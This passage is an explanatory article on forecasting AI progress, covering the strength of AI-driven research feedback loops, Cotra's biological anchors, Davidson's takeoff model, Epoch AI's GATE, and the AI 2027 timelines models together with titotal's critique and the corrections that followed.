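If the result is above 1, progress accelerates even if staff and chips don't grow. The calculation sets r to 1 because software efficiency, research staff and the supply of chips had all been roughly tripling every year. For the last term it uses 6.5, the number of points the Epoch Capabilities Index rises when effective compute grows by a factor of about 2.7 (equivalent to 15 points for a tenfold increase).

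With these values, the loop sustains itself if one extra ECI point raises research input by at least 15%. A 15% rise in research input eventually makes software 15% more efficient, which adds about another ECI point.

A comparison of two of Anthropic's models tests whether AI helps that much. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineers at all. For Opus 4.8, the comparison uses the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported. Spread over 16 points, that gain is about 9% per point, which puts the loop's strength just under 0.6. Research input would have had to rise roughly tenfold over those 16 points to reach the threshold.

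Cunningham and colleagues regard the fourfold figure as very likely an overestimate, and it covers labour alone. Correcting it would make the loop weaker. Other uncertainties could make it stronger, however:

- **The value of r.** If r were 1.8 or more, 9% per point would be enough. Eth and Davidson's range for fixed hardware extends to 2. One of the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list has software efficiency improving tenfold a year instead of threefold, which would put r at about 2.1 if research input grew at the same rate as before.
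- **The use of an average.** AI may help research more with each point than it used to. Suppose productivity rose by a factor of 1.3 over the first eight points and by a further factor of 3.1 over the next eight. The total gain is still fourfold, but the recent gain is about 14% per point, almost at the threshold.

They also describe a second way to estimate the middle number. Older data suggest that one ECI point is worth about as much as running 15 to 30% more copies of an AI. If a company spends its money efficiently, the effect on research depends on the share of its research budget it spends on running AI researchers. With a share of 20%, each ECI point would raise research input by 3 to 6%. Reaching 15% would require more than half of the budget if a point is worth 30% more copies, and more than the whole budget if it is worth 15%. The companies don't publish this share, but it is probably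 rising quickly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

This is partly why Cunningham and colleagues think the loop is getting stronger. They also cite a test of research decisions at Anthropic, in which the company's Mythos Preview model did better than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Claude models from 2025.

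But running an AI for longer soon stops helping. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that picks the low-hanging apples and leaves the rest. METR tested the idea on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*, people needed about 16 hours of work, worth about $2,500, for each 1% improvement. METR let six AI models spend up to $10,000 each on an already well-optimised version. The agents found some improvements cheaply, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars. If this is typical of AI research, a company can't get much further by running more copies of the same AI, so the feedback loop has to depend on each new AI being smarter than the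 last.

Two of the paper's co-authors, writing in METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), describe its calibration as "very loose" and a first draft. They don't find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming, and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### A loop five to ten times too weak

The futurist Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, a September 2026 guest post on Noah Smith's blog Noahpinion, he calculates that the loop would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply that, with the fourfold productivity gain, it would need to be less than twice as strong.

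A lower estimate of how much AI helps researchers is enough to produce a gap as large as Naam's. Greenblatt estimates that AI multiplies Anthropic's labour by 1.55. Spread over the same 16 points, that is less than 3% per point, which gives the loop a strength of about 0.18. If labour also has an exponent of 0.55, as in Greenblatt's formula, the strength falls to about 0.10. To reach 1, the loop would have to be 5.6 times stronger in the first case and 10 times stronger in the second.

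Naam expects AI to help less than benchmarks suggest, mainly because of OpenAI's data on its own research. OpenAI's models succeeded without human help on only 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Naam estimates that they succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take about 15 minutes. He estimates from benchmark scores that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the company's 2026 models, should manage tasks of about four hours, 16 times as long. He also notes that Anthropic's figures show AI collaborating on or leading more than 90% of research tasks, but completing none of them autonomously.

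These figures are stronger evidence against near-term full automation than against a strong loop. An AI that needs a correction every 15 minutes can still save a researcher hours of work, and the loop depends on how much time it saves. Naam also points out that OpenAI's July results were similar to the average for the first seven months of the year, which seems to be evidence that the loop isn't strengthening. But staff tend to give better models harder work, so a flat success rate could hide an improvement.

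Naam expects AI to improve itself autonomously at some point, but he thinks diminishing returns would keep this from running away unless someone makes a major conceptual breakthrough. He also says he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. Smith, who published the essay, is agnostic and doubts the answer matters much in practice, because he expects AI to become strongly superhuman in most respects either way.

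A loop that is too weak to sustain itself still speeds up progress while companies keep adding staff and chips. If its strength is s, software eventually grows 1/(1 − s) times as fast as it would without the loop. Growth is more than twice as fast at a strength of just under 0.6, but only 11 to 25% faster at Naam's 0.1 to 0.2.

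## How do the models anchored on the brain's computing power work?

The strength of the feedback loop affects how fast AI improves, but to predict when a particular AI will be built, a modeller also needs to estimate how much effective compute it takes to build. The first detailed models based this estimate on the human brain. Since the brain is generally intelligent, some amount of computation must be enough for general intelligence, so a forecaster can estimate that amount and work out when an AI company will be able to afford it.

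According to the AI Futures Project, the roboticist Hans Moravec used the brain's computing power in 1988 to predict human-level AI in 2010, and in 1999 he changed the date to 2040. Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used the same approach around 2000, and both predicted the late 2020s. All three started from the number of operations the brain performs each second. In a long draft report from 2020, usually called "Bio Anchors", the researcher Ajeya Cotra instead asked how much computation it would take to train an AI that can do what a brain does.

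### Six readings of the brain

Cotra wanted to estimate when "transformative AI" would arrive, meaning AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She measured training compute in FLOP (floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic). But it's unclear what counts as "training" a human brain, so she used six comparisons, or anchors, and gave each a weight. The figures below come from Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, a guide to her report, and assume the algorithms of 2020.

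| Anchor | Training the AI takes about as much compute as... | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain uses from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized neural network needs if it gets feedback within minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | A network needs if it runs like a brain but has only as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network needs if feedback takes hours or days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
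| Long horizon | A brain-sized network needs if feedback takes weeks or years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | All animals have used since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

She kept the last 10% for the possibility that every anchor is too low.

The "horizon" is how much experience an AI needs before anyone can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. A guess at the next word in a sentence can be scored right away, but it may take years to tell whether a plan for a company is good. Cotra considered the horizon her largest source of uncertainty, and her possible values ranged from one second to a billion seconds, or about 32 years.

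She then projected when someone could pay for the training. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute required every two to three years, that the price of compute would halve every two and a half years, and that after 2025 spending on the largest training run would double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest country's GDP. Together, these trends make effective compute grow about 2.5-fold a year. If the largest training run is ten orders of magnitude too small, closing the gap at that rate takes about 25 years.

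Combining the anchors with these trends gave a probability of about 8% that transformative AI would arrive before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. In Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky called the method the best available way to make a best guess, but he titled a follow-up for sceptics "'Biological anchors' is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines".

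### From 20% of tasks to all of them

In Cotra's model, AI doesn't help with AI research until transformative AI arrives. Davidson's Full Takeoff Model includes help from AI before that point. He describes the model in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation where he and Cotra both worked.

Davidson's finish line is AGI, which he defines as AI that can perform practically all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. His best guess, based on Cotra's anchors, is that training it would take 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. His starting line is AI that could readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that using the AI would be profitable and organisations could adapt to it within a year if they made this a priority. Davidson acknowledges that 20% is fairly arbitrary. A single success such as automated driving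 might be enough to reach 5%, and by 50% AI might already have transformed the economy.

The distance between the two lines is the effective-compute gap. Davidson's best guess is four orders of magnitude, so AI that can do 20% of tasks would need 10^32 FLOP, but he finds anything from one to eight plausible. His evidence is varied and weak:

- **Past language models.** Training GPT-3 took about 300 times as much compute as GPT-2. Davidson guesses that crossing the gap might take two more improvements of that size, or about five orders of magnitude.
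- **Brain size.** Among people, a 10% larger brain goes with about five extra IQ points. "Extrapolating heroically", as he puts it, a brain ten times larger would add 120 points, which seems more than enough. This suggests a gap of only one or two orders of magnitude.
- **Horizons.** If AI can learn the first 20% of tasks from quick feedback but needs month-long feedback for the rest, the gap is more than five orders of magnitude.
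- **Awkward workplaces.** It is often hard to automate only part of a job. An AI that can readily take over 20% of tasks may therefore have to be nearly good enough to take over all of them, which makes the gap smaller.

### How automation and investment feed back

At each step, the simulation multiplies software efficiency, computation per dollar and dollars spent to get the effective compute of the largest training run. It then looks up what share of tasks an AI trained with that much compute can do, and calculates how much this speeds up research.

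Suppose AI takes over half of the tasks in a research project. The people who did them move to the other half, so each remaining task gets twice as much human labour and the project's output at least doubles. The company can also run huge numbers of AIs on the automated half, which raises output further until the human tasks become the bottleneck. With Davidson's best guess for how severe the bottleneck is, automating a share x of the tasks multiplies output by:

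at least 1/(1 − x), and at most 1/(1 − x)^3

Automating 20% of tasks therefore gives a factor of 1.25 to 2, automating half gives 2 to 8, and automating 75% gives 4 to 64. The same reasoning applies to software research, hardware research and the whole economy. The full model adds a limit because some work needs equipment that neither people nor AIs can replace, such as the computing power used to run experiments in software research.

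More research input then improves software and hardware according to the growth law for ideas. Each doubling of cumulative research spending produces about 1.25 doublings of software efficiency and 5 doublings of computation per dollar.

In Davidson's model, investors respond to AI in a single step, called "wake-up", when AI can readily automate 6% of the economy's tasks. Human labour and equipment for hardware research then start to grow by 17% a year instead of 4%, and labour for software research by 25% instead of 20%. The share of the world's AI chips used for the largest training run triples every year until it reaches a cap. Davidson based these rates partly on wartime munitions production and on American defence and space research after the Second World War. He calls the treatment of investment "hacky". In a 2023 review on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander wrote that wake-up happens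 around 2034 in the model, which he already considered far too late.

### How long takeoff lasts

Davidson first estimated how long crossing the gap would take if nobody used AI to speed anything up. Simple arithmetic gave 8 years, and a more careful simulation with additional bottlenecks gave 12. Allowing AI to automate research and other work cut the estimate to 5. The median fell to about 3 years when he ran a Monte Carlo simulation with 10,000 runs. One reason is that he discarded draws implying that the AI of the time could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research, which ruled out many large gaps. Another is that in some runs AI research was easier to automate than other work.

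The table compares the simulations in which full automation arrives by 2100 with Davidson's all-things-considered forecast.

| Percentile | Years from 20% to 100% of tasks, simulations | Davidson's own forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 50th | 2.9 | 3 |
| 80th | 7.6 | 10 |
| 90th | 12.5 | 20 |

His own range is wider at both ends. The model assumes that AI improves smoothly and that companies deploy it without delay. A sudden jump in capability would make takeoff faster, while delays in collecting data, deploying AI and moving staff to new work would make it slower. All these figures describe what AI could do, and its use in the economy could lag behind.

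The length of takeoff depends most on the compute needed for AGI and the size of the gap, the two parameters for which Davidson had the least direct evidence. The returns to software research and how much researchers get in each other's way have the next largest effects. If AGI needs less compute, the gap can't be as large, and companies can cross more of it by using a larger share of existing chips. When Davidson lowered the median requirement from about 10^36 to 10^31 FLOP, the median takeoff shortened to 1.7 years.

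If the requirement for AGI stays the same, a wider gap makes takeoff slower but, surprisingly, brings AGI earlier, because AI that can do 20% of tasks then needs less compute, arrives sooner and has more time to help. Part of this effect comes from Davidson's code, which spaces the thresholds for all levels of automation in proportion to the gap. Suppose a user decides that the hardest tasks need a thousand times more compute than expected, and widens the gap to keep the 20% threshold where it was. The threshold for automating 5% of tasks then falls to about a twelfth of its previous level, and wake-up comes about two and a half years earlier, even though the user has no new reason to think that the easiest tasks need less compute.

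Davidson expected superintelligence within a year of AGI. A rough calculation shows why. If 20,000 good researchers double software efficiency every two years, a doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years. If ideas are 100 times harder to find by the time AGI arrives, the next doubling takes 4 million. A company that trained AGI with 10^32 FLOP over four months could run about 100 million copies on a tenth of the same chips. Dividing 4 million researcher-years by 100 million copies gives about two weeks, and Davidson allows a month. The calculation leaves out any shortage of chips for experiments, which he thought might slow progress, but not enough to change his forecast.

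### An economy that chooses how much to invest

Davidson himself chose how fast investment grows before and after wake-up. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) instead calculates investment within the model. GATE is an integrated assessment model that joins a model of AI development to a model of the world economy. Such models are best known from climate economics, where critics have long disputed their value.

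An imaginary planner runs the economy to maximize people's consumption over time, giving more weight to consumption today than to consumption later. Each year, the planner divides output between consumption, ordinary capital such as factories, computing hardware, and research on chips and algorithms. Spending on AI reduces consumption now but allows more automation later, which raises output and pays for further investment. The planner invests more if AI becomes more promising, so the model needs no wake-up threshold.

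The planner also divides the chips between training a larger AI, which increases the share of tasks that AI can do, and running more copies of an existing AI, which increases the amount of work done on tasks it can already do. Investing very quickly costs extra because factories and data centres are hard to build in a hurry. Users can also add a resource in fixed supply, such as land, which can hold back growth even after AI has automated everything else.

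This lets GATE forecast output, consumption and investment as well as capabilities. Any forecast of wages depends heavily on what happens to people whose work AI takes over, and GATE includes only two extreme cases, in which they either move smoothly to tasks that AI can't do yet or never work again. Real labour markets are somewhere in between, but modelling that would require predicting which tasks AI will take over next and how workers prepare for it.

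With its median parameters, GATE predicts AGI in 2034, according to the AI Futures Project. Epoch AI lists many simplifications in the model. It represents progress in algorithms as a single number and leaves out the supply of training data. Its list of tasks in the economy is fixed, although new technology usually creates new kinds of work. The model also treats manual and cognitive tasks as equally easy to automate, other things being equal, and leaves out productivity growth unrelated to AI.

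The planner is probably the weakest part of GATE. In the standard version, it knows exactly how AI will develop and weighs the benefits to everyone. Real investors are unsure whether AI will pay off, and they care about their own profits, while many of the benefits of research go to competitors and customers. GATE therefore calculates how much a well-informed society should invest, which may be far more than companies will. Epoch AI provides two optional additions. One makes investors uncertain about how much compute automation requires and lets them learn as AI improves. The other makes the planner undervalue research by an amount the user chooses, so investment again depends on a guess.

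### How the dates moved

Cotra's median was 2050. Davidson's Full Takeoff Model gave earlier dates, with a median of 2043 across his simulations and 2044 in a single run with his best-guess parameters. Letting AIs make up for less training by thinking longer about each problem moved that run about five years earlier, close to the 2040 date that people now usually quote. The AI Futures Project reports that newer data on compute and algorithms move the date to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

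John Crox made one such revision in 2025, in *Takeoff Speeds Update*. He replaced the model's growth rates with Epoch AI's newer measurements, which showed effective compute growing about 12-fold a year rather than 2.5-fold. This moved the model's date for full automation from 2040 to late 2034. He also lowered the compute requirement from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP, which on its own moved the date from 2040 to 2032. Both changes together gave late 2028, and his average across different scenarios was 2030.

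Crox's new growth rate is a rough measurement, but his new compute requirement is still a guess, based on current AI instead of the brain. He assumed that the AI systems of 2024 could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks, then used Davidson's guesses about the gap to work out how much more compute would be needed for 100%. He says that the 2.5% figure is hard to ground in data and that anything from 1 to 10% is reasonable.

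Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026) gives growth figures somewhat different from Crox's (3.6-fold expected and 10.7-fold observed) but finds the same main error. Cotra and Davidson were nearly right about spending and the price of compute, but they expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, and the actual figure was about 200%. In the example of a training run ten orders of magnitude too small, correcting this one number cuts the wait from 25 years to 13.

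Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on a study of image recognition, which found that the compute needed to match a 2012 system halved every 16 months. She used a longer halving time because she expected progress to be slower towards transformative AI than on a narrow benchmark. She also wrote that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model. Later research found that measured progress varies about tenfold with the difficulty of the task, and the 2012 standard had become easy.

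### Poor inputs or a structure that fits any date?

Alexander thinks the structure of Cotra's model was good. AI did improve mainly through more compute and steadily better algorithms, as she assumed, and correcting one or two inputs produces a forecast that would have looked impressive in 2020. He also argues that the stranger anchors did little harm, because the highest and lowest roughly cancel out and using only the most plausible one barely changes the result.

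*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) rejects this defence. Averaging several estimates helps if each is a noisy measurement of the right thing, but it can also hide that the method produces nonsense. The evolution anchor, for example, consists mostly of computation by nematode worms. The post compares Cotra to an economist whose growth forecast includes some probability of the Second Coming and some of an alien landing. The two might cancel out and leave a sensible growth forecast of 2.5%, but a government would still have good reason to doubt the economist.

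David Schneider-Joseph raised a more specific problem, which Alexander passed on in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*. Cotra estimated that the machine learning of 2020 was about 300 times less efficient than the brain, based partly on comparisons of dialysis machines with kidneys and of solar panels with leaves. Most of these comparisons would have given much the same answer 20 years earlier or later, but the model's computing requirement is supposed to apply specifically to the algorithms of 2020. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, 20 years of progress improves their efficiency by more than nine orders of magnitude, which is nearly the whole gap the model was meant to measure.

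The critics also disagree with Alexander about whether effective compute still works as a single measure. Since 2024, companies have made AI much better by letting it think longer before answering. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence* estimates that GPT-5 used at most about ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had used about a hundred times as much as the one before. The post treats this as the kind of change that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a critic of Cotra, had said would upset her calculation. Alexander considers it too small to matter over twelve orders of magnitude. One commenter on the post agreed with him, arguing that long thinking soon costs more than hiring a person.

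The shift from 2040 to 2034 is fairly good evidence that the original inputs were poor, since Crox only replaced assumed growth rates with measured ones. The further shift to 2028 is much weaker evidence because it depends on a new guess about the model's endpoint. The revised model's agreement with what many people in AI now expect also means little, because their impressions of current AI went into the revision.

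The structure can also accommodate a very wide range of dates. Davidson's own simulations gave a 10% chance of full automation before late 2029 and at least a 10% chance that it would not come before 2100. Daniel Kokotajlo recalls changing the parameters in Cotra's spreadsheet to values he found more plausible and getting a median of about 2030, two decades before hers. The date when full automation arrives could therefore hardly refute the structure, but forecasters can check its assumptions about spending, prices and algorithms every year.

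The faster effective compute grows, the less an error in the estimated compute requirement shifts the forecast date. A thousandfold error shifts the date by seven and a half years if effective compute grows 2.5-fold a year, but by less than three years if it grows 12-fold. By December 2025, the AI Futures Project considered benchmark results better evidence about the requirement than comparisons with the brain, and its own model extrapolates METR's time horizon instead.

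## How did the AI 2027 models work, and what did critics find?

*AI 2027* based its estimates on benchmark results instead of the brain. The scenario was published in April 2025 with two models of when AI would take over coding and a third of what would happen next.

Lifland told AXRP that the team did the timelines and takeoff forecasts fairly late. The takeoff forecast influenced the spacing of the scenario's milestones, but the models didn't generate the story. Otherwise, the forecasts mainly explained the team's reasoning. Errors in the models therefore weaken the case that 2027 was a plausible date, but fixing them earlier might not have changed the story.

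### The superhuman coder

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) predicted when a leading company would have a superhuman coder (SC). With an SC, the company could use 5% of its compute to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers. Each agent would finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. People might still have to decide which experiments are worth running. The SC milestone is much harder to reach than the later Automated Coder milestone, which only requires AI to match the output of the company's existing coders.

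### Extending the time horizon

The simpler of the two timelines models extrapolates METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate, starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 15 minutes. The forecasters had to guess how long the horizon must be for a superhuman coder (SC) and how quickly it would grow.

Lifland's median requirement was ten years of human work, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years. He thought six months might be enough on a company's real tasks. He raised the figure because METR's tasks leave out some difficulties of real work and the people METR timed were often new to the code and slower than a company's own experts. His co-author, Nikola Jurkovic, thought that about a month and a half would be enough.

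METR had found that the horizon doubled about every 7 months from 2019 to 2025, but every 3.5 months from 2024 onward. The forecasters chose a median doubling time of 4.5 months. Lifland gave a 45% chance that the doubling time would stay constant, a 45% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before, and a 10% chance that each would take 10% more.

They made three adjustments to the result. They added about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracted about one because companies' internal models are better than their released ones. They also shortened the timeline because AI would increasingly speed up its own development. In Lifland's version, AI made software progress 1.1 times as fast at the start and 8.5 times as fast when the SC arrived.

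Lifland's median was August 2027, with an 80% interval from October 2025 to 2039. Jurkovic's median was also in 2027.

### What a superexponential curve does

If the first doubling takes t₁ months and each later one takes d times as long as the one before, then:

time for n doublings = t₁ × (1 − dⁿ) / (1 − d)

When d is below 1, dⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total approaches t₁/(1 − d). With t₁ at 4.5 months and d at 0.9, infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months. The figures in the table are illustrative because they leave out the three adjustments.

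| Starting horizon | Target | Doublings needed | If every doubling takes 4.5 months | If each takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | One working month (167 hours) | 9.4 | 42 months | 28 months |
| 15 minutes | Ten working years (20,000 hours) | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 9 seconds | One working month | 16.0 | 72 months | 37 months |
| 15 minutes | Infinite | Infinitely many | Never | 45 months |

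Starting from a horizon a hundred times shorter adds 30 months under constant doubling but only about 8 months under the superexponential curve. The required horizon matters little for the same reason. Lifland's requirement was about 80 times as long as Jurkovic's, but on this curve an AI reaches it only about 8 months later. This helps explain why both forecasters arrived at 2027 despite disagreeing so much about what an SC needs.

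### Benchmarks and gaps

Lifland gave more weight to the second timelines model, "benchmarks and gaps". It first predicts when AI will score 1.5 on RE-Bench, METR's set of research-engineering tasks. The forecasters thought that score was roughly what the best human could achieve with eight hours per task. The best AI at the time scored about 0.6.

An AI that does well on RE-Bench might still be far from able to do an engineer's job, because the tasks involve little code and the AI can check its score as it works. The forecasters therefore listed the remaining difficulties and estimated how many months AI would take to overcome each one at the 2024 rate of progress. Forecasters from the company FutureSearch made their own estimates.

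| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks (time horizon) | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without automatic feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several interacting projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

The model then shortens the total to allow for AI's help with research. Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder was December 2028, Jurkovic's was in 2027 and FutureSearch's was in 2032.

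FutureSearch had the lowest estimate for the time horizon, so its later date comes from the other gaps. Its median estimates for those add up to about 62 months, compared with about 25 for Lifland and 17 for Jurkovic. Lifland and Jurkovic say they had less data for these gaps, except for cost and speed, and estimated them "much less rigorously". Most of the disagreement is therefore about the parts of the model with the weakest evidence.

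FutureSearch's post *Superhuman coding in AI 2027: not so fast* points out that even on a single project, a team of AI agents has to work out which approach to try first and who should do what. It also warns that forecasting within a fixed framework makes it hard to consider every factor. All the forecasters allowed for this by making their final forecasts no earlier than the model's results. Lifland's final median was 2030, Jurkovic's 2028 and FutureSearch's 2033.

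### From superhuman coder to superintelligence

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) assumes that the superhuman coder (SC) arrives in March 2027, as it does in the scenario, and predicts what follows. For each step, it estimates how long human researchers with a fixed supply of chips would need without AI, and then how many times faster AI would make software progress.

| Milestone | Speed-up from AI | Years humans alone would need to reach the next milestone | Median date |
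|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4, with a 15% chance of 0 | March 2027 (assumed) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 | July 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher, vastly better than the best human researcher | 250 | 95 | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | | April 2028 |

At five times human speed, four years of research takes about ten months, and at 25 times it takes about two. The simulation raises the speed-up gradually from 5 to 25 as the work proceeds, so the first step takes about four months. Over all three steps, 118 years of human research fit into 13 months.

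The speed-ups are guesses, though AI 2027 explains the reasoning behind them. It assumes that an SC would speed up coding about 100-fold but overall progress only fivefold, because researchers would still have to wait for experiments, discuss the results and choose what to do next. The 25-fold figure comes mainly from AI researchers' answers to questions about hypothetical situations.

The later human-only times are even less certain. For the last step, the 80% interval runs from 2.4 years to a million years. The AI Futures Project says some of these estimates depend on a value for the returns to research, r, that it derived crudely from its own estimate for the first step. It used 2.77 in one place and 1.56 in another. Both are above 1, so software progress in the model accelerates without new chips.

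Because the inputs are so uncertain, the model's 80% interval for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100. The model shows how a one-year takeoff could happen, but it does little to rule out a takeoff lasting decades.

### Was the curve justified?

In June 2025, a physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long critique of the timelines models after reading their code and the write-up. The authors responded briefly at first, then at length late that year in the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. They had offered to pay people for finding mistakes and gave titotal $500.

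titotal's main objection was that the authors had given so much weight to a curve that reaches infinity within a few years, with so little justification. One of their arguments was that growth had recently sped up. But this could be a temporary blip or a shift to a faster exponential, and many other curves also bend upward. titotal fitted two three-parameter curves to METR's data about equally well. One reached infinity by 2030, while the other reached only a few months.

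Another argument, in a footnote, supported the opposite conclusion. The authors had noted that companies were releasing models sooner after training them. Suppose a company finished one model seven months before its release and a later model one month before. The time between finishing the two models was then six months longer than the time between their releases, so progress was slower than the release dates suggest.

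The authors withdrew the footnote and agreed that their reasoning had been underdeveloped. They also agreed that the recent speed-up was weak evidence. But they decided that they should have given the superexponential curve more than 45%, for two reasons:

- **Infinite horizons.** An AI that beats people at coding tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon, which steady doubling can never reach with a finite amount of effective compute.
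- **Skills that carry over.** Long tasks depend heavily on planning, dividing up the work and noticing mistakes. An AI that learns to do this over one year may need little more to do it over two, while going from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks may require a lot of unrelated knowledge.

The argument from infinite horizons is fairly convincing that growth eventually becomes faster than exponential, but it doesn't show when. The authors accept that growth could stay close to exponential until shortly before the end. Lifland's intuition is that the speedup becomes substantial when horizons are somewhere between weeks and months long. In the illustrative table, reaching a horizon of one working month would take 42 months instead of 28 if doublings got faster only after that point.

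Lifland also estimated how hard various increases in the horizon would be, before checking what his estimates implied for the curve. Comparing increases at the scale of hours with those at the scale of weeks implied that each doubling took 7% less effort than the one before, while comparing weeks with years implied 30% less. By these estimates, the original model's constant 10% reduction was somewhat too high at first and too low later.

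### Why did the starting point hardly matter?

titotal also noticed that the superexponential curve reaches infinity on the same date whatever the starting horizon. Starting at 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes makes no difference, because t₁/(1 − d) doesn't include the horizon at all.

The authors replied that a shorter starting horizon should come with a longer first doubling time. They think doubling speed depends on how capable the AI is, so a much weaker AI should be at an earlier, slower part of the same curve. If a 15-minute horizon takes 4.5 months to double, a nine-second horizon should take about nine months. Reaching a one-month horizon from nine seconds then takes about 74 months instead of 37.

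This is a reasonable answer to the nanosecond example. But it means the starting horizon and doubling time must change together, and a user who changed only one in the original model would get a misleading result. The forecast also remains very sensitive to the doubling time and to d, which the April model fixed at 0.9 with no uncertainty. In a May update, Lifland added uncertainty about d, which moved the median by only about a month. He also made superexponential growth more likely as the horizon gets longer, which moved the median by five months.

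### An error in the speed-ups

The critique also led to the discovery of a bug. When titotal tested the model by backcasting, which means running it backwards and comparing the result with what actually happened, the assumed speed-up from AI fell below 1 in earlier years, as if AI had slowed researchers down.

Lifland had meant to interpolate the gain from AI, which is the speed-up minus 1. The code interpolated the speed-up itself. Halfway between 1.1 and 8.5, the two methods give:

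- **Intended:** 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87
- **Actual:** √(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06

The model therefore greatly overestimated how much AI would speed up research before the SC arrived. Fixing the bug made the median date nine months later.

The bug also affected how well the model matched METR's past measurements. titotal had found that the superexponential curve fitted them poorly and the exponential one somewhat better. After the fix, the superexponential curve fitted well and the exponential one did worse on the earliest points. The AI 2027 team says this was partly luck, since they hadn't tested the fit before publishing.

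The fit isn't strong evidence for either curve, because it depended heavily on an assumption about how useful AI had been to researchers in the past. METR's series also has few data points and combines three different benchmarks.

### The graph and the unused fit

Two of titotal's complaints were about presentation. The *AI 2027* website showed METR's measurements next to a steeply rising curve, which many readers presumably took for the model's forecast. Lifland had drawn the curve separately as a simplified illustration, in which each doubling was meant to take 15% less time than the last. He had planned to replace it with a real run of the model but ran out of time. The authors later found that the curve had a bug of its own, which made it rise too fast in 2025.

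Scott Alexander and Kokotajlo had both publicly compared new METR results with this curve and said the results seemed to support the forecast, though Kokotajlo added that it was too early to tell. The authors apologised for the bug but argued that it had made their case look weaker, because a typical run of the model showed lower horizons in 2025 and the new results would have looked even better next to it. This is a fair point about the speed of growth. But they concede that the results gave little evidence on whether growth was superexponential, which was the main point in dispute.

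The other complaint was that the write-up showed an S-shaped curve fitted to past RE-Bench scores, with the upper limit set by judgement, but the simulation didn't use it. The simulation instead took its dates from each forecaster's own estimate. The authors replied that the fit had informed these estimates, which the write-up listed, but agreed that the write-up could have been clearer. They also basically agreed that the RE-Bench step served no purpose, and dropped it from their next model.

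### Did the corrections make the model useless?

Peter Johnson, who also received $500, had already prompted larger changes. The April model assumed that if AI permanently doubled the speed of software research, software would improve twice as fast forever. Under the growth law for ideas, that boost fades because of diminishing returns. Accounting for this in the May update moved Lifland's median by 13 months.

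Together, the corrections moved the time-horizon model's median date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

titotal thinks people shouldn't base life decisions on a model like this without strong theoretical support or a good record of matching data. The authors say that people have to make such decisions anyway. Someone considering law school, for example, is implicitly assuming something about how soon AI will change the profession, and a flawed model can be better than an unexamined guess. They did add a notice to both forecasts saying that they rely "substantially on intuitive judgment".

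Both sides recommend plans that would work in very different futures. The corrected model still gave short timelines a substantial probability, so it supports including them in such plans. But the model couldn't be used to distinguish reliably between 2027 and 2029, since the choice of equations and a single coding error were enough to move the date by that much.

### Where five more years came from

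In December 2025, the group replaced both timelines models with the AI Futures Model. A single run of the old time-horizon model with Lifland's median parameters and superexponential growth put the SC in January 2027, while a single run of the new model put it in December 2031. The AI Futures Project attributes the difference to four changes.

| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Updated parameters, mostly about how the time horizon grows | 1 year |
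| Less help from AI before the SC | 2 years |
| Slower projected growth in compute and research staff | 1 year |
| Including experiment compute, so that labour alone no longer drives software progress | 1 year |

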